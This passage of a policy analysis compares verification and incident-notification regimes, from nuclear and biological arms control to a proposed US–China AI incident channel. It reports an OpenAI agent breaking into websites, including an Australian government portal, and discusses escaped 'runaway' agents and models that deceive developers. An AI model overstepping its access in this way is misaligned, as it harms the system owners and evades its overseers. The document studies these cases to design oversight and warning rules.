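The arrangement became controversial when Brazil was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant at Resende. In 2004 IAEA inspectors found parts of it covered up. The Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, reported Brazil's claim that its equipment was up to 30% more efficient than earlier designs and that competitors could copy it by looking at it. Brazil offered to let inspectors test the uranium going in and coming out, as well as the surrounding area. The IAEA wanted to see more of the machines to be sure that Brazil was not diverting material.

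Brazil and the IAEA settled in November 2004. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* reports that Brazil could cover the bearings in the first part of the plant but would redesign the casings in later parts. In return, Brazil accepted extra seals and surveillance where uranium entered and left the machines. The IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the arrangement would allow "credible inspections" while protecting commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005).

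An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose 1,000 kg of natural uranium enters the plant. About 0.711% of it, or 7.11 kg, is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The plant separates it into reactor fuel containing 4% uranium-235 and waste containing 0.3%.

| | Total uranium | Share that is uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes in | 1,000 kg | 0.711% | 7.11 kg |
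| Comes out as fuel | 111 kg | 4% | 4.44 kg |
| Comes out as waste | 889 kg | 0.3% | 2.67 kg |

The two outputs add up to the input. If the operator had removed 10 kg of fuel, inspectors would find 10 kg of uranium missing, including 0.4 kg of uranium-235, without needing to know how the centrifuges work. In practice, some uranium stays in the pipes and every measurement has some error, so inspectors must allow for small differences.

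The accounts would still balance if the operator secretly fed in undeclared uranium, so inspectors also want cameras at the entry and exit points, traces of dust to analyse and the right to arrive unannounced. In the 1990s, *Regional Safeguards Arrangements* (Marzo, Lee Gonzales and colleagues) described three unannounced inspections a year at a small Brazilian centrifuge plant, on top of six routine ones. ABACC and the IAEA still train together for this work. In December 2025, six inspectors from each agency took a course on Brazilian enrichment plants, held partly at Resende (ABACC, 2025).

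The covers aroused suspicion. Squassoni and Fite mention persistent rumours that Brazil was hiding a design it had obtained covertly from abroad. They also note that neither country had accepted the IAEA's additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activities. ABACC's methods work best at plants it already knows about. A former head of Brazil's atomic energy agency has claimed that the military kept working on a bomb after the government ended the programme. The government firmly denied this, and accurate accounts of declared uranium could not settle the dispute.

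### What differed

| | Britain, the United States and Russia | Argentina and Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | Two governments suspected the third of breaking a treaty | Both had run secret programmes and had decided against a bomb |
| Main evidence | Buildings, equipment and what staff said | Measured quantities of uranium |
| Choice of sites | Negotiated in batches of four | Set by a joint agency's yearly plan |
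| Military sites | Never opened | Open if they hold nuclear material |
| Who judges the results | Each government separately, in secret | A joint secretariat, which publishes its conclusion |

ABACC probably succeeded more because Argentina and Brazil were willing to be inspected than because of its procedures. Both countries had come to see a nuclear race as a burden, and their new civilian leaders wanted better control of the armed forces. In Russia, men who had run the weapons programme kept their posts after it officially ended. An agency like ABACC would have struggled to do much there, because the defence ministry would not open its laboratories.

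But procedures mattered too. Shielding aroused suspicion in both cases, but at Resende inspectors could make up for it by measuring uranium elsewhere in the plant. Inspectors at Obolensk had no similar measurement, because a biological weapons laboratory can grow what it needs from a tiny sample, so they could not account for its material by tracking quantities. This difference would have remained even if Russia had been as willing to cooperate as Brazil.

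ABACC's directors told Dunlap that founding the agency required compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspection. They disagreed about whether other rivals could meet these conditions. Orpet Peixoto, the Brazilian director, thought parts of the model might work even in the Middle East, while Fernández was more doubtful. Dunlap thinks the model is unlikely to work when only one of the rivals has nuclear weapons. No other pair of countries has set up such an agency.

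### Voluntary visits under the Biological Weapons Convention

In the 2010s, some BWC members tried a gentler kind of visit called a peer review, in which a government invites experts from other countries to see how it carries out the treaty and then shares the findings with the other members. France hosted a pilot in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed with a joint review, and Germany, Morocco and Georgia hosted exercises later in the decade.

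The early reviews dealt mainly with laws and with controls on dangerous pathogens. Germany went further in 2016 and showed visitors round an army microbiology institute in Munich. Russia had kept this sort of site closed in the 1990s, but Germany was under no serious suspicion, so it took less of a risk.

Georgia's exercise in November 2018 came closer to a real dispute. Russia had accused the United States of using the Lugar Center, a public-health laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, for secret weapons research. Georgia invited foreign experts to tour the site, read documents and question staff. They reported that the centre was notably transparent and that they had seen nothing inconsistent with peaceful work. Russia declined to send anyone and kept making the accusation.

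The hosts did not present these reviews as verification. A visit of a few days cannot establish what a laboratory did the year before or what the same government does elsewhere. But if an accuser turns down an invitation to look, other countries have some reason to doubt that it wants an answer.

### Russia's questions about Ukraine

Members also have two formal ways to demand an explanation. They promise under Article V of the treaty to consult one another about any problem, and any member can call a meeting to do so. A member that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, and members must co-operate if it does.

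Russia used both in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Since 2005 the American defence department had been paying for Ukrainian laboratories to store pathogens more safely and detect disease faster. Russia said documents it had found in Ukraine showed that this programme was a cover for weapons work.

The Article V meeting, only the second of its kind, took place in Geneva in August and September. Cuba had called the first in 1997, after accusing the United States of releasing crop-eating insects from an aircraft, and it ended without a clear finding. This time Russia put a long list of questions to the United States and Ukraine, which replied in writing and in person. Most of the governments that spoke supported the two countries. But decisions required consensus, and the final report recorded that members had not reached it.

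Consensus gives both sides a veto over the result. Russia could prevent the other states from declaring that its questions had been answered, so an accused state can answer every question and still not be cleared. The United States could likewise have blocked a finding against itself.

In October Russia made the first complaint under Article VI. It proposed that all 15 members of the Security Council form a commission to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the three Western vetoes. The Council did not investigate the accusation, and it did not find that the accusation was false.

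The proceedings were useful because they required the United States and Ukraine to put a detailed account of the programme on record, which an undecided government could compare with Russia's evidence. Russia also had to present that evidence to specialists from other countries, which is harder than making claims on television. But the proceedings helped to spread the accusation too. Russia could tell audiences at home and abroad that its questions had gone unanswered, and could cite a formal meeting and a Council debate as signs that the questions were serious.

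Thirty years earlier, Russia had been the one answering such questions, and its officials gave answers that visitors could see were false. In both cases, the lack of anyone to judge the answers was a bigger problem than the duty to answer. Rules could limit the abuse by requiring the accuser to hand over its evidence beforehand and say what would resolve its doubts. Independent scientists could then publish their opinion of both the evidence and the reply, whether or not the two governments agreed with it. In Ukraine, the scientists would also have needed access to laboratories during the war.

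### Evaluators inside AI companies

In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed having an outside evaluator work inside each leading AI company while it developed its models, a more permanent arrangement than a visit. Anthropic committed to accepting one, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same.

These evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, including continuing access to the systems that train models, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. They could test whether a model had developed specified dangerous abilities, which would trigger agreed checkpoints. They should learn of problems earlier than a regulator who sees only the finished product. They would also be much harder to mislead than someone on a two-day visit, because a company would struggle to keep up a cover story in front of someone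 who was there every week. The company could still hide a secret project from them.

China's binding rules apply when a company offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and must register before launch, and regulators can examine the training data and algorithms. Under newer Chinese guidance, developers should also check safety during training, but Zhao says the guidance gives no outside evaluator a legal right to keep watching. The binding rules could also miss some important models, because releasing a model's weights for anyone to download may not clearly count as a public service. They might not cover a model that a laboratory used only for its own research either.

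An evaluator in San Francisco would not be enough to reassure Beijing. The evaluator would be subject to American law and might have to keep its findings confidential. It could assess the company's models without knowing whether the American government had a separate project. Chinese officials would also have no way to tell an honest report from one that an American agency had edited. Foreign observers likewise did not believe Russia's commission of academics when it cleared a Russian institute in front of them in 1992.

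Amodei's proposals to preserve the American lead make this harder. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about the essay, a spokesman criticised "threat narratives" and did not say whether outside evaluators were a good idea.

Argentina and Brazil overcame their distrust by exchanging inspectors through ABACC, their joint nuclear agency. These inspectors can do their work while the most sensitive parts of a centrifuge stay covered, whereas an embedded evaluator is useful largely because nothing is covered. A Chinese evaluator with an employee's access to an American laboratory would see the methods that Washington accuses Chinese companies of trying to copy, so the United States and China could not simply swap evaluators on the same terms.

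American and Chinese specialists could start by agreeing on how to test for a dangerous ability, trying the tests on models that anyone can download, and comparing results. Each government would then know what a report from the other country's own evaluators meant, though it would still have to decide whether to believe it. Argentine and Brazilian technicians spent years on comparable work before either country let the other's inspectors in.

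## Will rivals warn each other of accidents and incidents?

Warning a rival requires less of a government than hosting a visit or answering a formal inquiry. Two governments agree that whichever is responsible for a dangerous event, such as a reactor explosion or an AI agent breaking into a foreign network, will tell the other. Neither has to open a laboratory or prove that it is keeping a treaty. The government that receives the warning can use it to protect itself, and is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

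The promise to warn applies just when a government is most tempted to stay silent. Suppose a government rates the embarrassment of admitting an accident at 3 and the harm of being caught hiding it at 10. Admitting the accident makes sense only if the government thinks the chance of being caught is above 30%. A captain whose ship has hit a foreign destroyer knows that the other crew noticed, but a company whose software has opened a few files abroad may expect that nobody will ever find out.

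### Choices in a warning rule

Negotiators have to decide what triggers a notice. A precise trigger, such as any launch of a long-range missile, leaves little to argue about but misses dangers that nobody foresaw. A vague trigger, such as any "serious incident", covers more but lets the government that caused the incident judge how serious it was. If the threshold is very low, officials could receive so many notices that they stop reading them, as many of the Biological Weapons Convention's contact points do with other countries' declarations.

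A deadline for reporting an incident can run from the event or from its discovery. A company can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but counting from discovery rewards it for not looking. Faster reports are also less accurate. One solution is to send a short first notice with the time and place, then add details as investigators learn them.

The people who know the facts of an incident seldom talk to foreign governments themselves. A software company may have to tell a regulator, which tells the foreign ministry, which tells its counterpart abroad, which has to find the engineers whose systems are in danger. Each handover takes time and gives somebody a chance to stop the message.

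A useful notice about a runaway AI agent might list the network addresses the agent used, the systems it reached and when, and whether its developer has stopped it. The recipient could then search its own records and block the agent. It wouldn't need the model's weights or a description of the flaw that let the agent escape, which a rival could exploit.

A state that reports an accident also needs some assurance about how its rival will use the notice. The rival might quote it in propaganda, cite it to justify sanctions or pass it to the victims' lawyers. Governments can agree to keep notices confidential, or not to treat a prompt notice as an admission of fault. But if they promised never to punish any reported incident, a state could escape punishment for a deliberate attack by reporting it as an accident.

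### Warnings between navies

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Soviet ships scraped the American destroyer *Walker* two days in a row in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Most of it is rules for captains and pilots, who must keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks. It also requires each navy to announce, in the ordinary radio broadcasts to mariners, anything it plans on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead. After a collision or another incident, the navies exchange information through the naval attachés at their embassies. Officers from both sides also meet every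 year to go over what has happened.

The people on each side were sailors, so they could judge whether a captain had come too close and discuss it without much publicity. American officials reported fewer dangerous encounters in the following years, though the general easing of relations in the early 1970s may explain part of the improvement.

Under the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the US and Soviet navies could be frank about an incident because the other side's crew had usually watched it happen. Negotiators left out submerged submarines, whose movements both navies kept secret. The agreement is therefore good evidence that rivals will discuss accidents they have both seen, but weak evidence that either will report one the other has missed.

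### After Chernobyl

The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive contamination on a worker's shoes, and Swedish diplomats began asking Moscow about it. Soviet officials announced the accident that evening, nearly three days after the explosion.

Five months after the Chernobyl accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it. A member must warn other countries "forthwith" of an accident whose radioactive release has crossed or may cross a border and could affect their safety. It has to give the time, place and nature of the accident, then pass on what it learns about the cause and the likely spread of the release. Members name contact points available at all hours, and can send notices directly or through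 the IAEA. They can mark follow-up information as confidential. A government has to report accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction as well as at its own plants.

The convention does not define "forthwith" in hours, and the country where the accident happened initially decides whether the release could affect other countries. Members also don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would do so voluntarily.

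In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No country reported an accident that could explain it. Scientists later traced the cloud to the southern Urals and concluded that it had probably come from Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, but Russia denied this. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to warn anyone even if Mayak was the source. Russia lost little by staying silent, because nobody could prove where the cloud had come from.

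Warnings about military accidents are even harder to get. In August 2019 an explosion during a weapons test on Russia's White Sea coast killed five nuclear specialists. In the following days several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending radiation data to the organisation that prepares for the nuclear test-ban treaty and, whatever the reason, other countries lost information when they wanted it.

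### Notices before a launch

A government can give notice of a planned launch without admitting that anything has gone wrong. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary 2002 agreement on ballistic missiles, more than 140 member countries agree to tell one another before they launch a missile or a space rocket. Each notice includes the general class of rocket, the expected launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. Austria runs the office that passes the notices on.

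The trigger for a notice under the Hague Code of Conduct is much clearer than in the nuclear accident convention, because a large rocket is either launched or not. Other countries with early-warning satellites would see many of the launches anyway, so a notice reveals little to them, and they can often tell when one is missing. But the code is not legally binding, and China, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan have not joined. Russia stopped sending notices for a time in 2008 because the United States was not sending any.

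States that stay outside a notification agreement sometimes give notice anyway. In September 2024 China told the United States before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China probably wanted the test to impress its rivals without starting a crisis, and a notice served both purposes.

A notice can also fail after it arrives. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who saw what might have been an American missile. Officers activated Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realised that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Norway had done everything a launch agreement could require, so the failure occurred between the Russian foreign ministry and the radar station.

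### Calls that nobody answered

American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a hotline in 1998. The following year American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to The Straits Times. Jiang Zemin, the Chinese president, took Bill Clinton's call about a week later. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan island. Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls for hours.

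The American and Chinese defence ministries added their own telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. China's defence ministry later said that the shootdown had not created a suitable atmosphere for a conversation.

The equipment was not at fault in any of these cases. Chinese officials may have lacked the authority to speak until the party leadership settled on a position, and refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Some in Beijing have long objected that a reliable safety channel would make American forces more comfortable operating close to China's coast.

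A notification system can avoid part of this problem because a written message does not need an immediate reply. At the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow opened in 1988, staff were on duty day and night to exchange written notices in standard formats. An official who receives a notice that an AI agent has escaped can pass it to network defenders before any minister has decided how to reply. A telephone call between leaders is better for explaining intentions, but both leaders have to take the call.

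### The channel for AI incidents

The United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and China's foreign ministry later confirmed that it would take place (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met He Lifeng, who runs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent said that the dialogue was now established and that Washington had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese account, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), confirms that the two teams discussed AI that weekend.

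Trump and Xi endorsed both ideas in Washington, and the White House announced them late on 25 September. In the American text, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version, published the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" in place of "SI". The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

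The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". When reporters asked about this, a Chinese spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American choice of term, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The difference is harmless if both governments mean the same technology, but many researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than any human. An official who wanted to avoid sending an embarrassing notice could argue that an ordinary AI agent was not superintelligent, so its incident did not have to be reported.

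Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what kind of notice each side would give. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash would count, and who would handle notices on each side. Different incidents would need different people, since a central bank could respond to a market crash but do little about a stolen model.

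The two governments also describe the dialogue's purpose differently. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to use it and to prevent the misuse of AI together (The New Indian Express, *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties*, 2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was more concerned with limiting it, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). A duty to warn need not conflict with that position, because it does not itself change each country's rules for its own companies, but it could if governments had to change those rules to learn of incidents.

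Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. He described the channel as a direct way for each side to alert the other to serious incidents. This description is vaguer than Washington's September proposal, which specified threats to national security.

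The table compares the channel with the older arrangements.

| | What triggers a notice | How soon | Who sends it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Collisions and other incidents; planned dangers to ships or aircraft | Three to five days ahead for planned dangers | The navies | Facts about the incident or planned action |
| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | A release that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | "Forthwith" | The government of the country responsible | Time, place, cause and likely spread |
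| Hague Code, 2002 | Launch of a ballistic missile or space rocket | Before the launch | The launching government | Class of rocket, launch period, area and direction |
| American–Chinese AI channel, 2026 | Not published; Bessent has mentioned "serious" incidents and threats to national security | Not published | Not published | Not published |

The governments may have agreed on more in private. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said they would need named contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. By late November, neither government appeared to have published any of these.

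It is also unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. Trump and Xi talked for an hour on 19 November, during a regional summit in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, which the two countries set up alongside the AI dialogue, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Neither side seems to have announced a meeting of the AI dialogue, though officials may have met without publicity. The leaders have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

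Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks. But Chan considers an AI arms-control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### An unwritten understanding about military AI

The main AI result from Shenzhen concerned human control, not notification. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA points out that no written statement after the talks included this. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but he did not mention the armed forces in that passage.

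Bessent also described the understanding in two ways during the same interview. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", but he also said that "no major military operation" should start without a human. If a general ordered an attack using drones that choose their own targets, that would satisfy the promise about major operations but break the broader one.

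A written statement would at least have shown which version the leaders meant. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was much narrower, but both governments included it in their published accounts, so each can quote it to the other.

Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. He fears that commanders under pressure will rely on what a machine recommends unless someone defines which decisions must stay with people. An officer who has five seconds to approve a target is still "involved", but nobody outside the command post could tell whether that officer had thought about it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after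 the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

A notification rule could help slightly. If an autonomous weapon fired without authorisation, its owner could tell the other side that nobody had ordered the attack. Xinhua's September list includes a plan for the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and that memorandum would be a suitable place for such a rule.

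### Eighty-four days on an Australian portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The company has since acknowledged that its agents broke into several websites, including the Australian one.

Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. The company took 44 to 74 days to discover it, depending on when in August it did so, and another 10 to 40 days to report it. The table shows when different rules would have required a warning.

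| Rule | If OpenAI learned on 1 August | If it learned on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Three days after the event | 21 June | 21 June |
| Three days after discovery | 4 August | 3 September |
| Fifteen days after discovery | 16 August | 15 September |
| What happened | 10 September | 10 September |

OpenAI could not have met the 21 June deadline because nobody at the company knew about the incident yet. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have brought the warning forward by one to five weeks. Under a fifteen-day limit, OpenAI's actual notice would have been on time if the company had discovered the incident on or after 26 August. To shorten the delay before discovery, a rule would have to make companies keep records of what their agents do and regularly search those records for signs of trouble.

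The United States and Australia are allies, but their governments have no published agreement that clearly covers such a case. If they had copied the 1986 convention, the American government would have had to warn Australia, because OpenAI is under American jurisdiction. But it could have done so only if OpenAI had told it about the incident. American nuclear power stations must notify their federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency, which allows the government to meet its obligations abroad. AI companies have no equivalent federal duty.

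California has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, generally within 15 days of discovering them. The reports go to the state's emergency office, which does not conduct foreign policy. The law also focuses on deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developers, so it might not cover an AI agent that read files on a foreign portal.

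The trigger for a warning has the same problem. Bessent's September proposal covered incidents that could threaten national security. Whether a few files meet that standard depends on their contents, and the Australian government was better placed to judge those than OpenAI. A workable trigger would therefore be an event the company can observe, such as an agent getting past a foreign government's access controls, and the victim would decide how serious it was.

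A warning arrives sooner if the company contacts the victim directly, as OpenAI did. That is simple between allies, but an American company might hesitate to call Beijing about a break-in when Washington accuses Chinese firms of copying American models. It would probably tell an American agency instead, and officials there might delay the message while they considered its consequences. A rule between rivals would therefore need a deadline for the government as well as the company. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told The Straits Times that private companies were the missing element in the proposed channel.

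If the portal had been Chinese, the silence could have been dangerous. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion was not a deliberate attack. Suppose that in June Chinese defenders had spotted the break-in and asked Washington about it. American officials would have asked OpenAI, which had found nothing and might honestly have said so, but two months later that denial would have looked like a lie.

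Under a better rule, the company would answer a question like this by searching its records for specific times and network addresses, then reporting by a fixed date. China would have to supply those details, which would reveal something about how it detects intruders, so even a duty to warn can carry a security risk for the victim.

China would also have to consider whether the claim of an accident was an excuse. Suppose investigators eventually trace 100 break-ins to American AI companies' machines, and find that 80 were accidents and 20 were the work of American spies using the companies as cover. The companies discover 48 of the accidents quickly, and the American government reports them before China complains. The government reports only one of the deliberate break-ins that early, since spies have little reason to draw attention to an intrusion nobody has noticed.

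| | Accidents | Deliberate break-ins | Share that are deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Reported before China complains | 48 | 1 | 2% |
| Not reported by then | 32 | 19 | 37% |

An early warning would be far more convincing than a BWC declaration that reports nothing suspicious, which cheating states can submit almost as easily as honest ones. If the explanation came only after China had complained, it would carry much less weight, because a spy agency would give the same one.

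The benefit of warnings depends on how quickly companies find their own accidents. If they discovered only 16 of the 80 in time, 64 accidents and 19 deliberate break-ins would go unreported. A break-in without a warning would then have a 23% chance of being deliberate, barely above China's initial estimate of 20%. Evaluators embedded in the companies might help if they looked for escaped agents as well as testing new models.

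## Do these arrangements last when rivals fall out?

Rivals most need information about each other's actions when relations are bad, which is also when they are most tempted to stop sharing it. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 strained several transparency arrangements between Russia and Western countries. Some ended, others continued in name only, and a few simple ones kept working.

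### Open Skies

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, let members fly unarmed planes over any part of one another's territory at 72 hours' notice and take photographs. Officers from the host country flew on board, and any member could get copies of the pictures. The pictures were sharp enough to distinguish a tank from a lorry but much less detailed than those from American spy satellites, so the flights helped countries without satellites the most. Members made more than 1,500 flights.

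From 2014 Russia limited Open Skies Treaty flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, saying that a long Polish flight had disrupted air traffic there. It also kept flights away from its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia that it recognises as states. In September 2019 it refused to let a flight pass over a large military exercise. The Trump administration cited these restrictions when it gave notice of withdrawal in May 2020, and the United States left the treaty that November.

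Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their pictures to Washington. It said it did not get the guarantees it wanted, and it left on 18 December 2021, less than ten weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

The flights would have shown the Russian build-up, but commercial satellites showed it anyway. The other countries lost pictures that Russian officers would have helped to take and could not easily have called fake. The treaty is still in force among its other members, few of whom have much reason to worry about one another.

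### The Vienna Document

The Vienna Document requires less. It is a political commitment among the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), last updated in 2011. Each state reports its forces every year, gives 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops, and accepts a few inspections. A state worried about another's unusual troop movements can demand an explanation, due within 48 hours, and then call a meeting.

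The Vienna Document, a less demanding arrangement, lasted longer than the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which set legal limits on tanks and aircraft. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 but continued to exchange information under the Vienna Document for years afterwards.

The document had loopholes. A state did not have to give advance notice of an exercise if it had not warned the troops taking part, and it could describe one big exercise as several small ones. Western governments accused Russia of using both. Closing them required every member's consent, and Russia refused to negotiate a new version while NATO was trying to contain Russia.

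In February 2022 Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troop build-up near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not reply by the deadline or attend the meeting Ukraine then called. The Baltic states asked Belarus about its joint exercise with Russia and got a reply they considered inadequate. The exercise was due to end on 20 February, but that day Belarus announced that the Russian troops would stay. Four days later some of them invaded Ukraine from Belarusian territory.

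Russia's failure to answer Ukraine's request was some evidence that it had no harmless explanation, since it could easily have given one. But this evidence was weaker than it now seems, because Russia had ignored a similar request in April 2021, during an earlier build-up, and had then withdrawn some of its troops. Western governments relied mainly on their own intelligence to predict the invasion. They say that Russia has since stopped supplying its yearly military data.

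### How New START ended

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country could also inspect the other's forces up to 18 times a year. They exchanged full figures on their forces twice a year and notified each other whenever missiles or bombers moved or changed status. The two countries stopped sharing this information in stages.

| Date | What happened | Stated reason |
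|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Both governments paused inspections | The pandemic |
| August 2022 | Russia refused to let inspections resume | Sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States |
| February 2023 | Russia suspended its participation | American support for Ukraine, including alleged help with attacks on Russian bomber bases |
| June 2023 | The United States stopped sending most notices | Russia's violations |
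| February 2026 | The treaty expired | It allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021 |

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares the exit terms of past treaties and notes that either party could leave New START with three months' notice. Russia instead announced a suspension, for which the treaty had no procedure, and said it would still respect the limits. The United States could count Russian silos and submarines by satellite, but without inspectors it could not check how many warheads each missile carried.

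In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The two governments did not agree to this before the expiry date.

A much simpler arrangement continued after the suspension. Under a 1988 agreement, the two countries tell each other before they test long-range missiles. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep sending these notices, and the United States said the same. Both had a strong reason to continue, because an unexpected launch could look like an attack.

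### Wassenaar with Russia inside

Russia has been a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls since it began in 1996. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each then decides under its own laws which exports to allow.

No member has left, but the lists can change only if every member agrees. Western officials say Russia has blocked most proposed additions since 2022. In September 2024 the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, with easier terms for exports to countries that adopted similar rules. A year later the European Commission added items to the European Union's list that members of the international export-control groups had been unable to adopt.

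Wassenaar still provides a common list, but the list is ageing. Members probably also tell one another less about sensitive exports, though outsiders cannot see these notices. A Western government that refuses to sell machine tools to a suspected Russian front company has an obvious reason not to explain the refusal to a group that includes Russia.

### Which arrangements survived

The table compares these arrangements with the yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which require even less.

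| Arrangement | What members had to accept | Condition in late 2026 | What rivals still learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Limits, detailed data, inspections | Expired | Nothing |
| Open Skies | Foreign flights over their territory | In force without the United States and Russia | Nothing about either country |
| Vienna Document | Yearly data, notices, a few inspections | In force, but Russia no longer supplies data | Little about Russian forces |
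| 1988 launch notices | A message before a missile test | Both governments said in 2023 that they would continue | When and where to expect a launch |
| Wassenaar | Common export lists and some reports | In force, with few changes to its lists | Some exports and refusals |
| BWC declarations | Forms that nobody checks | In use by a record number of countries | What each government chooses to report |

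Lighter arrangements tended to last longer. A government can keep filling in forms during a war, but admitting enemy officers to a missile base is much harder. The number of BWC declarations has even grown. By December 2025 members had submitted 117 for that year, the sixth record in a row (CBW Events, 2025). Yet these declarations do the least to change a rival's suspicions, and a state would gain almost nothing by leaving a system that reveals so little.

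The launch notices are more encouraging because they are simple, each side benefits immediately from the other's notices, and early-warning satellites can show whether a notice was true. The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, also still in force, has the same advantages.

How long an arrangement lasts is also a poor measure of its value. New START gave each side nine years of inspections before they stopped, and a military planner would surely prefer those to 40 years of forms that nobody checked. There are only six cases, and most involve the same quarrel with Russia, so nobody can say how much of the difference in how long they lasted was due to the arrangements themselves.

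### When every member has a veto

Rivals are more willing to join an arrangement that runs by consensus, because none can be outvoted. In a crisis, the same rule lets a state block whatever would embarrass it. The OSCE had hundreds of unarmed monitors in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion, but the monitors' mandate needed regular renewal, which all members had to approve. Russia refused, and the mandate expired on 31 March 2022.

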